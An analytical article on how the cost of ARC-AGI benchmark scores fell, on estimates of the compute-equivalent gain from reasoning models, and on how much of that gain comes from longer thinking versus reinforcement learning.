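Ord also predicted how soon such scores would become affordable. In January 2025 he put the cost of the larger run at about $3,000 per puzzle and the cost of paying an untrained person to solve one at $3. He expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3 each year, and computing itself to get about 1.4 times cheaper. Together these reduce costs about fourfold each year, and

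4^5 ≈ 1,000

so closing the gap would take about five years. After allowing for the uncertainty in these rates, his best guess was that AI would beat 88% at human-level cost in less than six years. He added that he did think it would take years.

It took little more than one. The table uses ARC Prize's current price for o3-preview.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
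| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, extra-high effort | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro comes from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). For GPT-5.2 Pro, Willison quotes ARC Prize's figure of a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency over o3-preview in one year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* covers the Gemini 3.1 Pro result, which ARC Prize verified. That model scored more than ten points above the 1,024-sample run at about 1/8,800 of the cost. At Ord's fourfold rate, his $3,000 would have fallen only to $500–$600 by then.

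Chollet's forecast was vaguer but closer to what happened. He estimated that paying a person cost roughly $5 per puzzle and expected AI to become competitive within "a fairly short timeline".

Ord's estimate was too long partly because he started from the cost of a very inefficient method. o3-preview used 172 times the compute to go from 75.7% to 87.5% because it simply made more attempts. At the slope of the o1 chart, about four times as much thinking would have produced the same gain and raised the cost from $27 to about $100. Falling from $100 to $3, a factor of about 33, would take two and a half years at Ord's rate, which is half his estimate but still about twice the actual time.

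The rest of the fall in cost is real, at least on this benchmark. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as the six-sample run at about 1/54 of the cost, and this comparison leaves out the inefficient run. The *Addendum* gives o3-preview's cost as $200 per puzzle, based on the $600 token price, which would make the improvement about 400-fold. The token price used can therefore change the comparison in dollars by a factor of seven.

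Familiarity with the puzzles may also have made them cheaper to solve. ARC Prize thought that even the released o3 had probably been exposed to ARC-AGI indirectly, because so much of it is public. Later models probably have been too. Costs on ARC-AGI-1 have therefore probably fallen faster than the cost of solving unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty.

### Cost curves on ARC-AGI-2

The original puzzles no longer distinguish the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 98.5% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, GPT-6.2 in November, and most of the leading models in between. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two human testers scored 97% and 98% on private puzzles from the same benchmark. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by current standards, scored 87.5%, the same score that o3-preview had needed 1,024 attempts to reach.

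ARC-AGI-2 left more room for improvement. Chollet expected o3 to score under 30% on it even with high compute, and the released o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort, for $2.52 per puzzle. By the end of 2025, a system built for these puzzles had won ARC Prize's annual competition with 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports 77.1% at $0.96 per puzzle for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 31.1% for its predecessor. The highest score in ARC Prize's results is 95.8%, for GPT-6.2, but those results don't include costs.

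To measure the effect of extra thinking, we need to compare one model at several effort settings. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* includes Claude Opus 4.8's scores and costs at different settings. The last column gives the gain in log-odds per tenfold increase in cost.

| Test | Cheaper setting | More expensive setting | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 88.0% at $0.67 | 92.5% at $2.33 | 0.96 |
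| ARC-AGI-2 | 62.2% at $1.68 | 72.1% at $2.74 | 2.1 |

The ARC-AGI-2 slope is very uncertain, because the cost rose only 1.6-fold and the semi-private set has 120 puzzles. Both slopes are well above o3-preview's 0.36, and the o1 chart's 1.39 lies between them. So in 2026, more effort still improved accuracy on these puzzles far more per tenfold increase in cost than o3-preview's extra attempts had.

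The gains shrink near the top of the scale. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the lines joining one model's effort settings typically flatten as thinking time grows. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and maximum effort, and its ARC-AGI-2 score rose only from 88.3% to 90.4% between those settings, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

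ARC Prize also lists Opus 5's result on each public puzzle at both settings. On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Opus 5 solved several at maximum effort that it failed at high effort, but it also failed some that it solved at high effort. On the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, maximum effort produced no new solutions, and Opus 5 failed one puzzle that it solved at high effort. The settings were separate runs, and chance alone would produce a few differences in each direction, so these results are weak evidence that longer thinking led the model to abandon correct answers.

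ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when the testing software carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories.

More effort per move did not raise the total cost of these games. With the simpler software, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. The cost presumably fell because Astra needed fewer moves when it did more thinking before each one. The run that scored 99.9% still cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 per completed game.

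## How is the gain converted into training compute?

A developer who wants a higher score can let a model think for longer or pay for a larger training run. To compare the two, researchers estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the reasoning model's gain. They express this as a multiplier, such as 10x, which puts gains on different tests into the same unit. But the multiplier usually comes from a curve fitted to only a few models, and a slightly different curve can change it greatly.

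### The definition

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the measure for techniques that improve a model after pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which it learns to predict text. Their definition has four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance.
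2. Add the technique to a model trained with the same C, and measure the improved performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG.

A technique with a CEG of 5 on one test may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, because more pre-training helps with almost everything, while the technique may help only with arithmetic or looking up facts. The CEG also applies only to one family of models, because the relationship between compute and performance varies between families.

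Step 3 is difficult because the larger model usually doesn't exist, so Davidson and colleagues often settled for a lower bound, which doesn't require a curve. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute. Toolformer's CEG on those tests is therefore above about 20.

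The same method gives a CEG above 9 on many tests for asking an ordinary model to work step by step, which takes about ten times as much inference compute. That gain is about as large as the estimates for reasoning models. Recent ordinary models such as GPT-4o already write out their steps, so the gain from a reasoning model is probably mostly in addition to the gain from working step by step.

### From two scores to a multiplier

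The most widely used estimate for reasoning models comes from Ho and Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025). For a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, they fitted an S-curve relating test scores to estimated pre-training compute. They then chose a reasoning model and the ordinary model they thought it came from. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score, and divided this by the pre-training compute of the ordinary model they had chosen.

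In log-odds, a logistic S-curve is a straight line:

log-odds of the score = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

The slope b is the gain in log-odds for each tenfold increase in training compute. If the ordinary model lies on the line, it follows that

CEG = 10^(difference in log-odds / b)

For example, OpenAI reported GPQA Diamond scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1. In log-odds, these are 0.02 and 1.23, a difference of 1.20. The training-compute multiplier then depends entirely on how steeply log-odds rise with compute.

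| Slope b | Effect of ten times the training compute on the odds of a right answer | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 7.4 | 4 |
| 1.25 | × 3.5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | × 2.5 | 22 |

A slope b of 1.25 reproduces Ho and Berg's result for this test. Because b divides the exponent, lowering it from 1.25 to 0.9 more than doubles the multiplier for the same two scores.

### The published estimates

Ho and Berg estimate that o1 at high effort has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of roughly 9x over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. They repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3 at high effort, and for two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME contest). Across these tests and model pairs, the CEGs lie between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x.

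Anthropic's was the only other model family with enough data. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both without extended thinking and with three different token budgets for the newer model, including 16,000 and 64,000. Larger budgets tended to give larger CEGs. With 64,000 tokens, the CEG was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The differences between tests may be partly noise, because OpenAI's models had larger CEGs on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude had larger CEGs on MATH.

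A factor of 10 would be unusually large for one improvement. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. Ho and Berg think that reasoning was plausibly a bigger step than the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, at least on these tests. But Josephson puts the Transformer's gain at 10–50x at large scale, which would be at least as large as a factor of 10 from reasoning.

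The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Josephson's is based on the error in predicting text. He and his colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 with and without particular changes and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same error. Three changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. No such experiment exists for o1.

### How well do we know the slope?

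Ho and Berg couldn't fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok because they had too few models from each family. Llama had no clear reasoning counterpart, and Ho and Berg had no compute estimates for Gemini. They say the data shortage was major even for the families they used.

Suppose the slope is estimated as 1.25 from two ordinary models, one trained with ten times the compute of the other. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. That makes the slope uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so the CEG could be anywhere from roughly 7 to 14. An error of a factor of two in one model's estimated training compute could by itself put the CEG anywhere from 5 to 18. Using more models would reduce these errors, but not a bias that all the models share.

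One such bias arises because each generation of GPT had better algorithms and data as well as more compute. The curve is fitted as if compute produced the whole improvement, so it is too steep and the CEG is too low. If compute alone would have given a slope of 0.9 and other improvements supplied the remaining 0.35, the CEG in the example should be 22 rather than 9. Ho and Berg acknowledge that their method may underestimate the gain for this reason.

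Guessing on GPQA Diamond biases the result in the opposite direction. Weak models' scores stay near 25% however much compute they get. If a logistic curve that starts from 0% is fitted to data that includes these models, the flat stretch will make the slope too low and the CEG too high.

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) fits a line relating GPQA Diamond accuracy to training compute across models from many developers. Most models below 10^24 FLOP did no better than chance. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the 26.7-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 would be equivalent to about 170 times as much training compute.

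That is almost certainly too high. Denain's data include recent models that score well for little compute, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These models make the line flatter than it would be if only compute changed. Still, the estimates of 9x and 170x come from the same kind of test and nearly the same pair of scores, and they differ mainly in which models the line runs through.

In OpenAI's results, o1's gain over GPT-4o was two to three times as large on mathematics tests as on GPQA Diamond, at 2.49 in log-odds on MATH and 3.34 on AIME 2024. For the CEG on AIME to be 10, every tenfold increase in training compute would have to multiply the odds of a right answer by 28. This is possible, since scores on that kind of problem may respond unusually strongly to pre-training. But similar CEGs on different tests then depend on very different slopes of log-odds against training compute,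 each with its own error.

### Which model did o1 come from?

The calculation also requires knowing which model the reasoning model was trained from. Ho and Berg assume that OpenAI trained o1 from GPT-4o, which they call its likely predecessor. They consider it more speculative to assume that o3 was also trained from GPT-4o, because OpenAI may have started from GPT-4.1. The choice of GPT-4o version matters less. Epoch AI measured about 49% on GPQA Diamond for the May and August 2024 versions, and using that score in the example raises the CEG from 9 to 10.

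A larger error is possible if GPT-4o doesn't lie on the fitted curve. Ho and Berg read the equivalent compute off the curve but divide it by the estimated compute of GPT-4o itself. If better training data puts GPT-4o's score seven points above the curve, the CEG includes that advantage as if it came from reasoning. With a slope of 1.25, this makes the CEG about 1.7 times too high.

For their Claude estimates, Ho and Berg assume that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, because Anthropic described 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5. But Anthropic released the two about four months apart and may have made other improvements in that time. Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is that better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given capability by about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. At that rate,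 four months of progress would cut it by 2.2x, with an interval of 1.3x to 3.7x. Some of this progress comes from reasoning training itself, so dividing the Claude estimates by 2.2 would overcorrect.

DeepSeek has named V3 as the base model for R1, but comparing the two doesn't help convert the gain into training compute. There are too few DeepSeek models to plot a curve of accuracy against training compute. V3 had also already learned from the output of an earlier version of R1, so its score includes part of the gain from reasoning.

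### Reasoning training also uses compute

Ho and Berg divide by the ordinary model's compute, as if reasoning training were free. They think the reasoning models in their sample probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. To allow for it,

net CEG = CEG / (1 + reasoning compute / original training compute)

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Including this compute in the training total lowers a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 9 to 7.5, which is a small correction compared with the uncertainty about the slope.

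Reinforcement learning may not be a small part of o3's training compute, because OpenAI used about ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1. If o1's reinforcement learning took 20% as much compute as its pre-training, like R1's, then o3's took 200%, and o3's CEG should be divided by three. Ho and Berg's limit of 20% holds for o3 only if o1's figure was 2% or less. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models got 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in everything afterwards, until reasoning models changed this in about September 2024. Counting only pre-training is therefore less safe for newer models.

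### Leaked questions and impossible training runs

Ho and Berg also warn that some models may have seen the test questions in training. If o1 had memorised the answers to ten GPQA Diamond questions that it would otherwise have missed, the true CEG in the example would be below 6. Leaks into the largest ordinary models would instead make the curve steeper, and so make the estimate too low.

The largest estimates refer to training runs that nobody could carry out. Ho and Berg point out that there isn't enough text to pre-train a model with many orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4. Model size and training data are usually increased in proportion, so 100 times the compute requires ten times the text, which for DeepSeek-V3 would be 148 trillion tokens. A developer could use synthetic text, but this would probably change the relation between compute and performance that the estimate relies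 on. An estimate of 100x may therefore mean little more than that no ordinary model of the same family could have reached the score.

### A different multiplier for every token budget

Each of these estimates applies to a particular amount of thinking. The o1 chart shows this because every point on it is the same model. The table is illustrative. It uses GPT-4o's 9.3% on AIME as the starting score and a slope of 3.34 for training compute, which makes the CEG exactly 10 at o1's reported score of 74.4%.

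| Thinking compute, relative to the left edge of the chart | Accuracy | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 80% | 12.5 |

For the same trained model, the gain from reasoning is equivalent to multiplying training compute by less than 2 or by more than 12, depending on how long the model thinks. The multiplier for short thinking is too low if OpenAI made the short chains of thought by interrupting long ones.

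The CEG of a reasoning model therefore varies with the number of thinking tokens, and a single figure gives its value at only one token count. Most published figures are for high token counts, since developers and testers prefer to report a model's best score. When test scores level off as tokens increase, the CEG levels off too.

The multiplier also leaves out the compute used for thinking. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens per question as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens. Davidson and colleagues list the extra inference compute next to each CEG, and a figure such as "10x" for a reasoning model should be reported the same way. In a separate calculation, Ho and Berg also tried to estimate how much of the gain comes from thinking longer and how much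 from the training.

### Estimates by other methods

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for a second estimate that doesn't depend on a single test. The paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model one capability number, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, that together best predict the scores. For example, GPT-4o gets a capability of 1.77 and o1 at high effort gets 2.28.

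They then measured how capability rises with training compute within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in each generation share the same algorithms and data, so this avoids the main bias in the GPT curve. On average, capability rose by k = 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, which gives

CEG = e^(difference in capability / k)

Ho and colleagues used k to estimate yearly progress. Applied to pairs of models, it gives the following results.

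| Pair | Difference | CEG with k = 0.168 | CEG with k from 0.20 to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1, high effort | 0.51 | 21 | 13–70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) and 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 tokens | 0.25 | 4 | 3.5–8 |
| GPT-4o and o3, high effort | 0.74 | 82 | 40–480 |

The o1 estimate is about twice Ho and Berg's figure for GPQA Diamond, as one would expect if their curve was too steep. But the evidence for k is limited. Each Llama generation has only four models, and the newest generation has a much lower k than the others, which Ho and colleagues can't explain. The estimates also assume that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models respond to compute as Llama does. The third row probably includes a good deal of progress unrelated to reasoning, since OpenAI had months between GPT-4o and o3 to improve other things.

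The same numbers give a lower bound on o1's CEG that doesn't depend on k. GPT-4.5, an ordinary model that OpenAI probably trained with more compute than GPT-4o, scores 2.09, well below o1. On this index, o1's CEG is therefore greater than the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, ran a controlled experiment on small models in which the starting model is known. For each of five sizes of Qwen2.5, they fine-tuned two versions on the same prompts, one using a larger model's direct answers and the other using that larger model's answers with its reasoning included. The table gives average scores on open-ended mathematics.

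| Parameters | Direct answers | With reasoning | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7% | 22.4% | 1.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1% | 43.7% | 5.5 |
| 3 billion | 39.9% | 55.4% | 3.3 |
| 7 billion | 45.0% | 66.3% | 5.4 |
| 14 billion | 53.6% | 74.7% | 6.0 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, comes from the log-odds formula with a slope of 1.20, fitted to the five models trained on direct answers. It assumes that all five models were pre-trained on the same amount of text, so that compute grows with the number of parameters. The multipliers are 3 to 6 for all but the smallest model, somewhat below Ho and Berg's central estimate. These models learned to reason by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so the result isn't a direct check on o1. But it does show that adding reasoning to the training answers, with nothing else changed, can be equivalent to multiplying training compute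 several times.

Boizard and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about reasoning because they compare models at equal training compute, and the reasoning examples are 5 to 20 times as long as the direct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers matched a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on open-ended mathematics and took 1.6 times less compute to train. These figures must leave out pre-training, because otherwise the larger model would have taken more compute. Their comparison is the right one for someone choosing among free pre-trained models, whereas a CEG estimates how much more pre-training would have been needed for the same gain.

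The low multiplier for the smallest model suggests that the gain also depends on the starting model's size. Ho's 2026 article describes a similar effect for the Transformer, whose advantage over an older design grew from 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If reasoning training also helps larger models more, a multiplier measured on GPT-4o will be too low for its successors.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports a growing advantage, though it measures progress over time, not against compute. On three of its four measures of capability, reasoning models show a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Epoch AI cautions that the split between the two kinds of model isn't clean, because more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Developers have also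 kept spending more on training, so the faster trend can't be converted into a CEG without knowing how much they spent.

No newer estimate has replaced the original one. Ho's article still lists roughly 10x for early reasoning models and says developers publish too little about the compute they use after pre-training to establish a trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the institute's work up to September 2026, contains no later CEG for reasoning models. The figure has also entered policy debates, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* citing a 10x gain on the same three tests.

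A better estimate would require training ordinary models with many different amounts of compute, giving each the same reasoning training, and testing them at several token budgets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar experiment in chess. The researchers pre-trained models of 10 sizes with 11 compute budgets, trained them on examples of reasoning about chess puzzles, and then applied reinforcement learning. For a given model size, more pre-training still led to better results after the training on examples. The largest budget was 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about one fifty-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

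## How much of the gain comes from thinking longer rather than from reinforcement learning?

A reasoning model differs from its base model in two ways. Reinforcement learning has changed its weights, and it writes far more before it answers. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 combines both effects, although developers pay for the training once and for the extra text every time the model answers. If most of the gain comes from the extra text, a user who wants short outputs will get little of it.

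### An even split

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has the same weights whether extended thinking is on or off. With thinking off, they attributed its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reasoning training. They then divided the CEG with thinking on by the CEG with thinking off to get the contribution of longer thinking. The two contributions were roughly equal. Because they multiply, if the total CEG is 10, each is a factor of about 3.2.

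Ho and Berg concede a flaw in this split but don't correct for it. With extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet still writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, because it works through the problem at greater length in its visible answer. Some of the gain they attribute to training therefore comes from longer thinking.

### Ord's correction

In October 2025, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used the same data to make the correction:

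1. Plot the accuracy of 3.7 Sonnet at each setting against its average number of output tokens, on a logarithmic axis, and draw a straight line through the points.
2. Read off the line's value at the average length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This estimates what the reasoning model would score if it wrote as little as its base model.
3. Subtract 3.5 Sonnet's actual score. The gap is the effect of training.
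4. Count the rest of the gain, from that point on the line up to the reasoning model's best score, as the effect of longer thinking.

| Test | Training | Longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the base model's answers, so the line rises by about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, using 2.5 times as many tokens adds 7.5 points. With extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet should then score about 13.5 points above 3.5 Sonnet, with more than half of that gap coming from length. Ho and Berg's method credits the part that comes from length to training.

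The 82% applies only to the largest token budget. The training effect stays at 6 points while the effect of length keeps growing, so the share depends on the token budget used for the comparison. The table follows Ord's line for MATH Level 5.

| Length, relative to the base model | Training | Longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 points | 9 points | 60% |
| 10 times | 6 points | 19 points | 76% |
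| 30 times | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |

### The base model and the straight line

Ord shares Ho and Berg's assumption that Anthropic added only reasoning training to 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic made other improvements, they probably raised the whole line and account for some of the 6 points. As Ord points out, reinforcement learning would then have contributed even less than he estimates. His estimate could also be too low, because 3.5 Sonnet was a finished product and its training may already have included some reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which the 6 points would leave out.

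The assumption of a straight line is less well supported. Epoch AI's data cover 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and with three token budgets, so the line is based on at most four points. All of them are at greater lengths than the base model's, and step 2 extends the line down to between a half and a third of the shortest measured length. A real curve flattens out near the bottom of the accuracy scale, so the reasoning model would probably do better at that length than the line predicts, and the effect of training would be larger.

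This matters most for Mock AIME, where the base model scores close to zero. Ord says that the straight line accounts for part of the 92%, and that an S-curve is probably more accurate there. He reports that training still has a substantially smaller effect than length with any S-curve he could fit. The share also depends on the scale used to measure the gains. Suppose the base model scores 8%, the reasoning model scores 12% at the same length, and its best score is 57%. These are the same gains of 4 and 45 points, but in log-odds they are 0.45 and 2.27, and the share from longer thinking falls from 92% to 83%.

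On GPQA Diamond, the estimate is sensitive to small errors because the total gain is only 24 points. The share from thinking longer would be 71% if the base model's true score were three points higher, and 56% if it were three points lower.

The line presumably also bends at long lengths. Ord has since guessed that it becomes somewhat less steep when a chain of thought exceeds the model's context window (1 million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol) and the software has to condense the earlier reasoning.

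Longer thinking therefore probably accounts for more than half of the gain on all three tests at high budgets, but the exact percentages are not reliable. They also describe only one pair of models, and Ord has not repeated the calculation for other companies' models.

### Ten times the training for three times the tokens

The Claude comparison covers the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. To find out what further reinforcement learning adds, Ord compared the two panels of the o1 chart. Increasing thinking 100-fold raises AIME accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold raises it only from about 33% to about 66%.

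The gain from reinforcement learning is 1.37 in log-odds, or 0.69 per tenfold increase, against 1.39 for thinking. So ten times the training doubles the odds of a right answer, while ten times the thinking multiplies them by four. If x is the increase in thinking that gives the same gain as an increase of y in reinforcement learning, then

1.39 × log₁₀(x) = 0.69 × log₁₀(y), so x ≈ √y

Ord's rule is that ten times the reinforcement learning compute raises accuracy about as much as three times the thinking tokens. Matching the gain from 100 times the tokens therefore takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

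OpenAI showed a longer training curve when it launched o3. It covers a factor of 1,000 in training compute for o1 and another factor of 10 for o3, and accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%. That is a gain of 0.76 in log-odds per tenfold increase in training compute, close to the o1 figure. With this slope, ten times the training compute would raise accuracy as much as 3.5 times the thinking tokens.

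The presenters did not say what the horizontal axis measured. Epoch AI argues that it almost certainly measures only the compute used for reasoning training. The earliest o1 point has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores about 25%, which would be very unlikely if the axis also included pre-training compute.

Ord also checked the rule against curves of accuracy against tokens. o3, trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. The similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 fits the rule only if GPT-5 received another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which Ord assumes.

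These checks probably overstate the gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI may have improved o3 in other ways, or trained it from a better base model. Also, nothing indicates that OpenAI kept thinking length fixed as training went on. If o1's answers lengthened during training, as R1-Zero's did, some of the rise in its training curve comes from longer thinking.

The growth of chains of thought during training could even explain why the slope is half as steep. If the average length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If accuracy also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with attempts of constant length.

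Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information to learn from. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes tasks that take more than a million tokens and end in either success or failure, so the model gets less than one bit per million tokens. It estimates that reinforcement learning at the frontier yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. But a constant disadvantage, however large, would only shift the curve to the right. The disadvantage would make the slope shallower only if it grew during training, as it would if chains of thought got longer.

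### How much compute did reasoning training use?

Whether ten times the training for three times the tokens is worthwhile depends on how much compute the training used to begin with. Developers publish little about this, and the available figures differ greatly.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10^20 FLOP | Under 0.01% |
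| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10^23 FLOP | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | About 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not published | About 100% |

The estimates for Phi-4-reasoning, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and R1 come from Epoch AI. Microsoft ran only 90 training steps, with eight attempts at each of 64 problems per step. But both Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on reasoning from other companies' reasoning models, so the low figures are weak evidence of what o1 needed. Ord takes the figure for Grok 4 from a chart in xAI's launch video.

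The two DeepSeek figures are hard to reconcile. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the 3.75% for R1-Zero, apparently as a share of GPU-hours. The 20% for R1 comes from an estimate that DeepSeek generated and trained on about 2 trillion tokens. To perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 100,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have to average 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP per second. DeepSeek's H800 chips are roughly as fast at arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Large training runs usually achieve 30–40% of the peak.

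At 30% of the 16-bit peak, 100,000 GPU hours is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the pre-training compute. R1 was trained further after the R1-Zero stage, but that training would have needed several times as much compute as R1-Zero to bring the total to 20%, so the lower figure is more believable. With that figure, counting R1's reinforcement learning would reduce a CEG of 9 to about 8.7 rather than 7.5.

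The only public figure on reinforcement learning compute for o1 and o3 is that o3 used ten times as much as o1. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. As an illustration, Ord supposes that reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as pre-training for o1 and 10% for o3. Total training compute would then have risen by only 9%, with the same gain as tripling the tokens in every answer.

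As reinforcement learning's share of training compute grows, each further tenfold increase in it raises the total by a larger factor. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's chart suggests for Grok 4, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord concluded in late 2025 that developers might get one or two more jumps in reasoning ability this way, after which scaling reinforcement learning would no longer be possible with only a small increase in total compute.

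### Steeper training curves

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies directly to Ord. It agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, more inference compute often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. But it advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because Ord read his slopes off a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. Ord did have too little data, but the complaint about the axis is only partly fair, since the later version of the o1 chart has relative numbers.

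Epoch AI's other objection is that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of training, and that methods have probably improved since. If a better method doubled the slope of the training curve, ten times the training would raise accuracy as much as ten times the tokens. Epoch AI cites ScaleRL, a training recipe that Khatri and colleagues developed using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. In their comparison, its curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1.

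Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate R after training compute C with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how sharply the curve rises. In one set of experiments, B was 2.01 for ScaleRL. When B is 2, a tenfold increase in compute centred on C_mid produces 82% of the total gain, and the next tenfold increase adds only 9%.

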